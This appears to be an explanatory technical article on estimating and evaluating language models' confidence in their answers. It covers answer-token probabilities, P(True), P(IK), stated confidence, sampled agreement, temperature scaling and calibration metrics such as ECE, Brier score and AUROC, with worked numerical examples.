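# Measuring a language model's confidence in its own answers: token probabilities, P(True), P(IK), stated confidence and temperature scaling

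## What the different confidence scores are probabilities of

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that people use to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Researchers get this number by reading the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, asking the model whether the answer is true, training it to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, or asking it for a percentage. These methods can give very different numbers for the same question, largely because the numbers are probabilities of different events.

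A good score helps a system decide when to abstain or hand a case to a person. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a diagnosis network that passes control to doctors when its confidence is low. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, are motivated by honesty, since an honest system has to judge accurately the extent of its knowledge.

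### From logits to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

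Sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. A setting called the temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, and each token comes up as often as its probability implies. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead.

A base model is trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, first on examples of good responses and then on human preferences or other rewards. In a base model, a token's probability estimates how likely the token is to come next in text of this kind. Post-training pushes the model towards responses that earn reward, so the probability then describes what this model tends to write, which need not match how any body of text continues.

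### What calibration requires

A score is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Confidence scores are perfectly calibrated if, among all answers that receive confidence p, a share p is correct. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right.

Calibration is a property of a population of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show by itself that 0.8 was a bad score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that reports 0.7 for everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its scores, however, don't help identify its mistakes. The ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones is a separate property called discrimination. Researchers usually report calibration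 as expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination as AUROC, while the Brier score reflects both.

Two perfectly calibrated scores can therefore give different numbers for the same answer. Similarly, if one forecaster gives the yearly frequency of rain as the chance of rain every morning and another looks at the sky first, both may be calibrated, but they will disagree on most days.

### Writing an answer, being right, and being able to answer

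The formula above contains the word "correct", but some of the numbers called confidence are not probabilities of being correct.

Answer-token probability is the probability that the model writes a particular string. It is a product with one factor per token:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, state that this likelihood differs from the probability that the answer is correct. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make a similar point from philosophy. Researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, but a token probability could stand in for confidence only in claims of the form "this token follows this text".

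The probability of an answer string can be far too low as an estimate of whether the answer is correct. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the claim itself is in no doubt. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) start from this observation in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Questions with several right answers have the same effect. One question in the paper asks for any prime number below 208. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 46 correct answers would give each about 0.02, even though all of them are right.

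The token probability of an answer can also be far too high. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final tokens is conditional on that reasoning, and Ma and colleagues note that answer tokens can be very likely even when the reasoning is mistaken. A model that has just listed the first presidents as Washington, Jefferson and Adams will be nearly certain to write "Adams" as the third, although the third was Jefferson.

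Multiple-choice questions bring the two events closer together. If the model sees the options and answers with a letter, each answer can be written in only one way, so the letter probabilities are divided among competing claims. Kadavath and colleagues consider visible options crucial to their format, because without them paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would compete with each other.

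P(True) and stated confidence both estimate the probability that a particular answer is correct. To obtain P(True), a researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". To obtain stated confidence, the researcher asks the model to give its confidence as a number or a phrase and uses what it writes. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world, namely whether the answer is right according to accepted truth. This holds even when the model produced the answer itself.

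Papers name and classify P(True) differently. Lin and colleagues call their version the "indirect logit". Ma and colleagues group it with methods based on token probabilities, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) groups it with stated confidence, as a way of having a model rate a proposed answer. Both groupings are defensible, because P(True) is a token probability, but the token expresses the model's judgment of the answer and isn't part of the answer.

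P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly when sampled at temperature 1. It doesn't depend on any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK) a question about the model, since different models know the answers to different questions, and they define its true value as the fraction of temperature-1 samples that are correct. By this definition, a model can have a high P(IK) without knowing the answer in the ordinary sense. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that named integers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) would be about 0.75 even if it didn't know what a composite number is.

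### One question, four numbers

Kadavath and colleagues use the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" in one of their prompts. The answer is Thomas Jefferson. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a model, sampled at temperature 1, writes "Thomas Jefferson" 48% of the time, "Jefferson" 14% of the time and "The third president was Thomas Jefferson" 10% of the time. The other 28% of its answers are wrong. It writes "John Adams" 16% of the time, "James Monroe" 8% and assorted other names 4%.

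In this sample, the model writes "Thomas Jefferson". If each name is one token and the answer stops there, the answer-token probability might be 0.50 for "Thomas" times 0.96 for "Jefferson", which is 0.48. This accurately measures how often the model writes exactly these words, but almost half of the remaining 0.52 goes to other phrasings of the same answer.

A researcher then shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true. The model puts 0.81 on "True", 0.09 on "False" and the rest on irrelevant tokens. Dividing 0.81 by 0.81 + 0.09 gives a P(True) of 0.90. When asked instead for its confidence as a percentage, the model writes "95%". Both numbers are probabilities that the answer is true, but they differ because they come from different prompts and different ways of reading the output. The difference doesn't show that either is wrong, and finding out which method is better calibrated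 would require a large set of graded answers.

The true value of P(IK) is 0.48 + 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.72. A trained predictor that sees only the question returns 0.70. This is lower than P(True) because P(IK) takes into account the chance that the model samples a wrong name.

The contrast is sharper if the model happens to draw "James Monroe":

| Score (invented values) | Event | Model wrote "Thomas Jefferson" | Model wrote "James Monroe" |
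|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The model writes this string | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| P(True) | This answer is correct | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Stated confidence | This answer is correct | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| P(IK) | The model answers this question correctly when sampled | 0.70 | 0.70 |

P(IK) is the same whichever answer the model samples, so it can help decide whether to ask this model the question, but not whether a particular answer is right. It is also defined for answers sampled at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, the same model would write "Thomas Jefferson" every time and always be right, yet the true P(IK) would still be 0.72. Checking P(IK) against greedy answers therefore tests it against a different event from the one it is defined for.

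Researchers often report sampled agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, alongside these scores. Grouping the samples by meaning avoids the trouble with paraphrases and gives an agreement of about 0.72 for Jefferson, but agreement still measures what the model tends to write. It equals the true P(IK) here only because the most common answer is right. If the model had learned the wrong name and written "John Adams" in 72% of samples, agreement would still be 0.72, but the true P(IK) could be at most 0.28.

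Temperature scaling is a correction to a score, so it does not have its own row in the table. If P(True) runs too high across a set of questions with known answers, one can fit a single number T on that set and divide the logits by it. With T = 1.5, the P(True) of 0.90 above becomes 0.81, which is still a probability that "Thomas Jefferson" is correct. Temperature scaling is easy to confuse with sampling temperature because the arithmetic is the same, but sampling temperature affects what the model writes, while temperature scaling changes only the number reported with the answer.

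These scores need not measure a model's beliefs. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers call a model confident, they generally mean it literally, since they say they aim to build honest systems. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief, and they warn that the usual methods might fail to track such beliefs even if they exist. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Researchers can still measure calibration without settling what, if anything, the scores reveal about the model's inner states, because calibration compares the scores with outcomes.

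### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on access. Answer-token probability and P(True) both require the model's token probabilities, which programming interfaces report as logarithms, or "logprobs". Models with downloadable weights provide them, but many of the leading closed models do not. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove logprob requests whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software ignores such requests and returns an empty field. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to J_Kvt confirms that the Gemini 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended.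 For such models, the remaining scores are stated confidence and sampled agreement.

Checking the calibration of any score requires correctness labels, which record whether each answer is right. The labelled-data column below covers only the data a method needs to produce its score.

| Method | Token probabilities | Extra model calls | Labelled data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Yes | None | No | No |
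| P(True) | Yes, for "True" and "False" | One per answer; more if the prompt also shows other samples | Only if the prompt includes solved examples | No |
| P(IK) | No, but usually access to the weights | One pass over the question, plus many samples per training question (30 in Kadavath and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | No | None if requested with the answer, one if requested afterwards | No | Optional |
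| Sampled agreement | No | Several per question | No | No |
| Temperature scaling | Logits of the score it corrects | None | Yes | One fitted number |

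## Grading the answers and measuring calibration

Every metric below compares confidences with correctness labels, which are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The metrics rely on these labels being correct, so a grading mistake affects all of them.

### Correctness labels

Grading is easy for multiple-choice questions, where the grader compares letters, and for programs that come with tests. Short written answers are harder. Suppose the reference answer for the third US president is "Thomas Jefferson". Under exact match, an answer counts as right only if it is the same string, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so "The third president was Thomas Jefferson" counts as wrong. Under containment, an answer is right if the reference appears anywhere in it. The full sentence then passes, but so does "Thomas Jefferson or John Adams", and "Jefferson" alone still fails. Some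 papers instead measure how many words the answer shares with the reference, or how similar the two are in meaning, and call the answer right above some threshold, so the choice of threshold also affects which answers count as right.

The alternative to exact match is a model judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer and grades the answer as right or wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the judge because exact match would have marked too many correct answers wrong.

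Model judges are now the most common way to grade answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 39% used a model judge, 28% word overlap, 21% exact or approximate matching and 9% human labels. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic grading checked it against human judgment. Human graders sometimes disagree too. When two people graded the same answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

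### The metrics

In the formulas below, c is the confidence in an answer, y is its label and N is the number of answers.

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence, because the centre of the bin can mislead when answers cluster at one end. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on very few answers.

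ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The absolute value doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for language model calibration, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident.

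The Brier score and the negative log likelihood (NLL) need no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Both are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being correct. NLL penalises confident mistakes much more. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum. A wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the NLL infinite, so anyone scoring stated percentages has to cap them slightly below 100. Papers on classifiers usually compute NLL from the probability of the true class, which differs from the NLL above when there are more than two options.

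AUROC measures discrimination:

AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_correct = c_wrong)

Here c_correct and c_wrong are the confidences of a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

The accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate a system would be if it answered only when it was confident enough. One sorts the answers by confidence, keeps the top 10%, 20% and so on (the coverage), and plots the accuracy of the answers kept. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. Tian and colleagues report this area as "AUC", which readers can mistake for AUROC. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, but its accuracy-coverage area equals the model's overall accuracy. Tian and colleagues report an area of 0.418 for one method on TruthfulQA,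 a set of questions about common misconceptions, but that doesn't necessarily mean the method ranked answers worse than chance.

### Ten answers and two scores

Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are correct. Score A is 0.6 for every answer. Score B is 0.9 for six answers, five of them correct, and 0.2 for the other four, one of them correct.

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Every pair of answers ties on confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

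For B, the bin at 0.9 has an accuracy of 5/6, a gap of 0.067, and the bin at 0.2 has an accuracy of 1/4, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.06. The Brier score is (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.162. The 6 correct and 4 wrong answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 15 pairs and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (15 + 4) / 24 = 0.79.

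| Metric | Score A | Score B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 | A |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.162 | B |
| NLL | 0.67 | 0.51 | B |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | B |
| Accuracy-coverage area | 0.60 | 0.77 | B |

B is more useful although its ECE is worse. Someone who accepts only the answers B scores at 0.9 gets five out of six right, while A's scores don't help them choose between answers. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is a sensible baseline for judging reported Brier scores.

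A high AUROC can mislead as well. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each. A score equal to each question's chance of being answered correctly has perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. It separates easy questions from hard ones, but gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose the grader marks one of the five correct answers at 0.9 as wrong because the model phrased it differently from the reference. B's ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.16 and its Brier score from 0.162 to 0.242, while its AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.70. B's NLL rises to 0.73 and A's to only 0.71, so this one grading error makes A look like the better score on NLL.

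With many answers, the damage depends on whether the errors are related to the score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that unrelated errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. The size of the pull is easy to work out. If a share r of the answers labelled correct really are correct, and a share s of those labelled wrong are in fact correct, then

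measured AUROC − 0.5 = (r − s) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The highest AUROCs fall the most, but their order stays the same.

Grading errors that are related to the confidence score can change how confidence methods rank. Santilli and colleagues study the example of answer length. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and some word-overlap measures also give longer answers lower marks. A score based on that probability therefore seems to predict correctness better than it does, because the score and the marks both depend partly on length. Santilli and colleagues also compared grading methods with human grading of 450 answers and found that model judges agreed best with people. They warn, however, that using the same model as the judge and the source of confidence could create a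 new shared error.

Ilia and Aziz found that bad grading lowered the measured performance of informative confidence scores the most and even raised that of some weak ones, which random errors alone can't explain. Checking a judge's accuracy is not enough, because they found that judges with similar accuracy could rank the confidence scores quite differently. Ilia and Aziz recommend computing the final metric with both human and automatic labels on a sample. In their experiments, about 100 human labels per model and dataset were enough to separate good judges from bad ones.

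### Several quantities called ECE

Guo and colleagues use equal-width bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. For multiple-choice questions, they count only the option the model considers most likely, and they note that including all options would make the ECE smaller. Tian and colleagues define ECE as the average "(squared) error" in each bin. The brackets leave it unclear whether they square the gaps, but their results suggest they don't. For one method on SciQ, a science question set, the ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling are both 0.309. An average of squared gaps could be that close to the Brier score only if nearly every bin were entirely right or entirely wrong.

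These definitions give different values for score B:

| Definition | ECE of score B |
|---|---|
| Ten bins of equal width, absolute gaps | 0.06 |
| Ten bins of equal width, squared gaps | 0.004 |
| Two bins of five answers each, absolute gaps | 0.08 or 0.12 |
| One bin, absolute gap | 0.02 |

The third row has two values because one of the answers at 0.9 has to join the four at 0.2, and the result depends on whether that answer is correct. Ties like this are common with stated confidence.

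ECEs from different papers therefore can't be ranked unless the bins, the gaps and the choice of predictions all match. Recent papers still use different bins. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten bins of equal width, while *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and sets the number of bins from the sample size, giving 11 for 1,000 questions. Within a single paper, the order of the methods may well stay the same when the bins change, as it does in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026).

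### Small samples and intervals

Even a perfectly calibrated score almost never has a measured ECE of 0. In a bin of 20 answers with confidence 0.7 and a true accuracy of 0.7, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.7 by about 0.08 on average, purely by chance. ECE uses absolute gaps, so these errors don't cancel out across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 predictions and 15 bins of equal width, and ECE consistently indicated substantial miscalibration.

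The example's ten answers are far too few to estimate ECE reliably. Even if score B were perfectly calibrated, with true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.2, its ECE on ten answers would average 0.13, so the measured 0.06 is no evidence that B is miscalibrated.

The same effect appears in real data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) draws repeated samples from 771 test sentences. As the sample size rises from 50 to 500 sentences, the mean ECE falls from 0.263 to 0.240 and its standard deviation falls from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 probably understates the uncertainty, because samples of 500 from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily.

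Binning can also make the gap look too small, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Using fewer bins makes this worse, but using more leaves fewer answers in each bin and increases the effect of chance. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect of chance is smaller for more accurate models. In one family of image classifiers, the more accurate models looked either better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins.

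Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Debiased estimates** subtract the error expected from chance in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found these best for models that are already well calibrated.
- **The sweep method**, which Roelofs and colleagues introduced, uses bins of equal size and keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to language models. It assumes that accuracy really does rise with confidence. A score that ranks answers badly may end up with only one or two bins, which can hide its miscalibration.
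- **Smooth ECE** replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, using a bell-shaped curve for the weights, so that nothing jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge. *ConfidenceBench* and *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) report it beside ordinary ECE. It is still a measure of calibration alone, so it does not solve the problem of score A.

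None of these fully removes the difficulty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no method can reliably estimate the squared-gap version of ECE without assumptions about the data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) advises anyone who must use bins to add the bin width to the result. With ten equal-width bins, that adds 0.1, which is more than many of the ECEs in Tian and colleagues' tables.

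A metric should be reported with an interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws N answers at random with replacement from the N available, recomputes the metric, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two scores on the same answers, one should recompute the difference in the metric in each draw, since the same hard questions affect both. Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling measures the variability of ECE but not its bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) therefore bases its interval for the squared-gap version of ECE on a debiased estimate.

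### The effect of accuracy

ECE and the Brier score also depend on how often the model is right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model with accuracy a that gives the same confidence q to every answer. Then

ECE = |a − q| and Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If two models always report 0.95 confidence, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.05, even though they report the same confidence. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in accuracy.

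Yang and colleagues propose comparing models only on questions that both answer correctly or both answer wrongly, or reweighting one model's answers to match the other's accuracy. These controls often reversed which model looked better calibrated. But they also change what ECE measures. A perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.9 has an ECE of 0.3 after its answers are reweighted to an accuracy of 60%. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's confidence scores needs the ordinary ECE, while the controlled versions help explain why two models differ. The controls are largely unnecessary when a paper compares several scores for the same answers from the same model, because the accuracy is the same.

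A model with very low accuracy can also score well on calibration metrics. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 answered 23.1% of four-option questions in Chinese correctly, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 23.2%. Low confidence in mostly wrong answers gives a good Brier score even if the model does no better than guessing, and the paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics in such cases.

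### What developers report

Developers of leading models rarely publish any of these metrics. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The older GPT-4 report included some calibration results.

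They argue that calibration scores are missing more because of convention than because of difficulty. Most of the benchmarks in these documents cover multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, which already have correctness labels, and a model can state a confidence on almost any task. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. They agree that researchers still have to define confidence and correctness for long, open-ended text.

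Adding only a column for ECE would favour more accurate models, and a method that gives every answer the same confidence could get a perfect result. Developers could avoid both problems with little extra work by publishing the confidence and label for every answer. Others could then compute any metric with any choice of bins.

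## Reading confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens

Token probabilities give a measure of a model's confidence without asking it another question or training it. In multiple-choice questions, the probability the model assigns to its chosen option can serve directly as the probability that the option is correct. This usually doesn't work for free-text answers, because the model can word the same answer in many ways and the probability is split among them.

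### Multiple-choice questions

For a multiple-choice question, the prompt gives the question, lists the options with letters and ends with "Answer:". The researcher reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token, then divides it by the sum of the probabilities for all the letters. Suppose a model puts 0.72 on B, 0.05 on A, 0.02 on C, 0.01 on D and the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. The probabilities for the four letters sum to 0.80, so the confidence in B is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

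Models usually treat "B" and " B", with a leading space, as different tokens, and reading the wrong one can miss most of the probability. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses leading spaces in the prompts for this reason. Scoring options by log probability is common, and Katz notes that the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, applies it to hundreds of benchmarks.

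The total probability of the answer letters is worth checking before dividing by it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that post-trained models often open with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", and their first-token probabilities then match their accuracy poorly. If the letters' probabilities add up to only 0.02, the division still produces numbers that look normal, but they describe replies that begin with a letter, which the model almost never gives.

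### Free-text answers

Suppose a model answers the question about the third US president with "Thomas Jefferson". It gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.70 and then "Jefferson" a probability of 0.98. Researchers turn these into one number in several ways:

- **The product** is 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686. With log probabilities, one adds −0.357 and −0.020 and raises e to the power of the result. Strictly, the product should also include the probability that the answer stops there, which this example takes to be 1.
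- **The geometric mean** is the square root of 0.686, or 0.828. For an answer of n tokens, it is the nth root of the product.
- **The first token alone** gives 0.70.

The product of the token probabilities falls as answers get longer, even when the added words don't make the answer less likely to be right. The geometric mean removes most of this effect, but it isn't the probability of any event, and it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a ten-token sentence contains nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.40, the product is 0.37 and the geometric mean is 0.90. The first token's probability is a useful measure only if that token separates the possible answers. "James" begins both James Monroe and James Madison, and "The" could begin almost any answer.

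The model in the example also gives the bare answer "Jefferson" with a probability of 0.20. Both strings name the same man, so the probability that the model answers Jefferson is at least 0.686 + 0.20 = 0.886. At most 0.114 is left for other presidents, and some of that may belong to longer sentences about Jefferson. Treating the whole 1 − 0.686 = 0.314 as doubt about the fact would overstate that doubt almost three times.

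### Sampled agreement

Sampling avoids the need to list every phrasing of an answer, which would be impossible. The researcher asks the same question many times at temperature 1, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence in that group's answer. In the example, the share would approach 0.886 or a little more as the number of samples grew. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models whose developers withhold token probabilities.

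In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 samples per question. For short mathematical answers, they extract the final answer and clean up the notation. For trivia, they use another language model to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". Mistakes in the grouping change the confidence, much as grading mistakes change the correctness labels.

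The share of the largest group also tends to be too high in small samples, because the same samples are used both to pick the winning answer and to measure its share. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) identify this as a winner's curse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. If a model gives two answers to a question equally often, one usually comes out ahead by chance in ten samples, and the leading answer's share averages 0.62 instead of 0.50.

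Wang and colleagues therefore choose the answer with one set of samples and measure its share in another. In the two-answer example, the average share is then 0.50. The corrected share can be slightly too low, because the first set sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most common one. The corrected and uncorrected shares are nearly equal on easy questions and differ on hard ones, so a larger gap is a sign of a harder question. Experiments on five commercial models, from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families, matched these predictions.

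Neither version corrects a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

### How well letter probabilities match accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, along with TruthfulQA, the reading test QuALITY, the logic test LogiQA, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

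With lettered options in the prompt, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these, including the difficult LogiQA. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and improved further with solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy and ECE were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on tasks it often got wrong. The solved examples came from the test sets themselves, though, and someone with a new task may have none.

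Calibration was poorer in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the chosen one in full. Kadavath and colleagues expected letters to help because each option then corresponds to a single token.

Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", which substantially lowered accuracy and worsened calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. The replacement makes some questions ambiguous, but they judged it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

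This limits what good calibration on letters can show. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare the listed answers, while "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of them is right. A confidence of 0.9 in the letter B is best read as the probability that B is right, given that one of the options is. If the list contains no right answer, the letter probabilities still sum to 1.

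### Loss and entropy as signs of knowledge

For free-text answers, Kadavath and colleagues tried several scores that might separate the questions a model can answer correctly from those it can't, but they did not try to calibrate the scores.

One measure of confidence was the average loss of the answer's tokens. The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a low average loss means a high geometric mean of the token probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, correct answers tended to have lower loss. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with tests, the model did badly on all the problems where its answer had a high loss. Kadavath and colleagues avoided the total loss because harder programming problems need longer answers, so the total would partly measure length.

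Another score was the entropy of the answers, which rests on the idea that a model that knows an answer will repeat it, while a model that doesn't will invent something different each time. They drew 200 answers per question at temperature 1 and estimated

H(answer | question) = average of −ln P(answer | question)

On TriviaQA, questions that the model answered correctly had lower average entropy. On HumanEval, however, the AUROC of entropy fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem, so high entropy no longer indicated that a model couldn't answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy isn't a robust measure of what a model knows, especially for more capable models. They saw the same decline when they put 30 sampled answers into one prompt and measured the average loss over the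 whole text.

Semantic entropy is a later version that groups the answers by meaning first. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines it as the entropy of the groups' total probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. In the Jefferson example, if a single wrong name gets the remaining 0.114, the entropy is 0.83 over strings but 0.35 over meanings. Grouping deals with paraphrases, but it doesn't help when a question has several different right answers. A model that can name dozens of primes will still have high semantic entropy when asked to name one.

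### What post-training does to the probabilities

The results above are for base models. Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained on human preferences, and these seemed badly calibrated until the researchers divided the logits by 2.5. This didn't surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same contrast in two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU. The plots group the options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them and show how often the options in each group were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made calibration significantly worse. Both versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested, so a drop in accuracy doesn't seem to explain the worse calibration.

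The GPT-4 plots don't show whether the cause is post-training or the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, running the post-trained versions both with and without the template.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, with template | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, no template | ECE: post-trained, with template |
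|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training and to 0.22 with the template, so most of the increase came from post-training. Accuracy improved for every model, which on its own would lower the ECE of an overconfident model. ECE roughly doubled for the larger Llama model but rose almost sevenfold for the smaller Gemma model.

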